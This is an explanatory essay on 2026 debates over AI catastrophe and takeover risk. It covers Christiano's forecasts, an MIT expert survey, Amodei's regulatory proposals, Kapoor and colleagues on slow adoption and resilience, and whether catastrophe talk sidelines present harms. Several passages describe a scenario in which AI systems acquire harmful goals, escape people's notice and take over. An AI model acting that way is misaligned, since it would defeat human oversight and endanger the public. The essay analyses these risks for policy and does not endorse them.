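Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI capable of overthrowing a government could exist within a year (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*). He puts the risk of a takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). If both figures describe the same systems and the same year, his estimates imply a roughly 30% chance of a takeover once such systems arrive.

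Nobody can check these probabilities against past takeovers, and a year without a takeover would hardly test them. An observer who gave equal weight to Christiano's 10% and a sceptic's 0.1% should still give Christiano's figure a weight of 47% after such a year. Tracking whether AI speeds up AI research as much as he expects would be more informative, because his forecast depends heavily on that.

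MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who judged dangerous capabilities, competition and weaponisation to be the most severe risks. They put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of risk, if organisations carry on as they are. But the survey's definition of catastrophe included a financial loss of $100 billion, which a bad cyberattack could cause without killing anybody, so the result doesn't mean that most experts share Christiano's fear.

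Christiano wants the companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. He argues that China could otherwise steal a very powerful system, and an American company then could not risk slowing down even if it saw its own models going wrong. According to Patel, Christiano thinks no current method has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He hopes AI systems will help find a better one.

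Amodei also wants to slow down, though by less. Global Issues reports that in September he proposed outside evaluation of models, more coordination between companies and cooperation between governments, and that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed. In a November essay, he asks for legislation that would require risk assessments, place evaluators inside companies and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

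That suspicion is reasonable, but it isn't an argument against every proposal. An inspector inside Anthropic would restrict Anthropic, and lawmakers could exempt small developers.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) agree that advanced AI will transform society, but they expect this to happen only as fast as people and organisations change. Before relying on a new system, however capable, a hospital, for example, has to test it, train staff and settle who is liable. Besides training models to behave well, the three authors want a broad set of other defences. They think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from failures.

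Their argument is convincing for AI that organisations adopt voluntarily. If it is right, judges and doctors will not hand over their work in a single year, which would give regulators time to learn. It is less convincing for theft, cyberattacks and takeover, because an intruder doesn't need the approval of the organisation it targets. An AI system that helps to develop its successor inside one company also faces far fewer institutional barriers than one that treats patients.

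For Christiano's scenario to happen, AI research has to accelerate greatly, training has to produce systems with harmful goals, and people have to miss or ignore the signs, all within a short time. Kapoor and colleagues treat AI improving itself as an open question that needs evidence. That seems right, given how fast AI has advanced this year and how little anyone knows about where self-improvement would lead. Secure backups, outside testing and protection against theft would be useful whoever is right. A halt to algorithmic research would also delay medical and scientific benefits, so it is harder to justify unless one gives Christiano's forecast considerable weight.

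### Whether talk of catastrophe pushes present victims aside

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Some researchers replied that the letter focused on speculative dangers and neglected the harm AI companies were already causing. Another warning that year compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Campbell and Kleinman saw a "brutal double irony" in it, because its signatories included the heads of companies that were building the technology and had the power to make it safer.

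Sinha (2026) wrote in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that safety concerns "completely hijacked" the debate in September 2026, and that this happens at least once a year. AlgorithmWatch stresses that superintelligence is hypothetical and not inevitable. Domino and Weedon fear that once people treat risk as a fault inside a model, responsibility passes to the companies and technical experts who evaluate it. Better tests for dangerous capabilities do little to help a woman get a fake nude removed or receive compensation for it.

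The reply is that both groups want many of the same rules. Türk and Amodei both ask for outside checks on what models can do. Teachers', actors' and other unions, parents' groups, Pause AI and the Future of Life Institute all support *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which aims to keep people in charge of AI. Evan Greer, director of the digital-rights group Fight for the Future, distrusts the companies' leaders but takes the danger seriously. In the group's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), she asks for strict regulation that holds companies accountable for past harm and prevents more.

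The overlap is limited to the supervision of developers. Certifying the strongest models would not give a caseworker access to the tenant's file, raise a data labeller's pay or protect a town's water. Some groups that campaign for present victims therefore make separate demands. In July, Amnesty and more than 50 other organisations and experts asked governments for ten measures to make AI safe for children, according to Save the Children.

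It is hard to show that concern about future harms has taken attention from current ones, or the reverse. California legislators acted on both, with laws on catastrophic risks and companion chatbots that took effect in January 2026. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems this year, but it also banned nudification apps.

Attention to catastrophic risks is more likely to displace attention to present harms within a single law than between separate laws. California's law on catastrophic risks, for example, leaves out deaths such as Adam Raine's. A law could require serious incidents to be reported from the first death. Families would then have a record to use in court, and researchers would get earlier warning of faults that could do far more damage in a stronger model.
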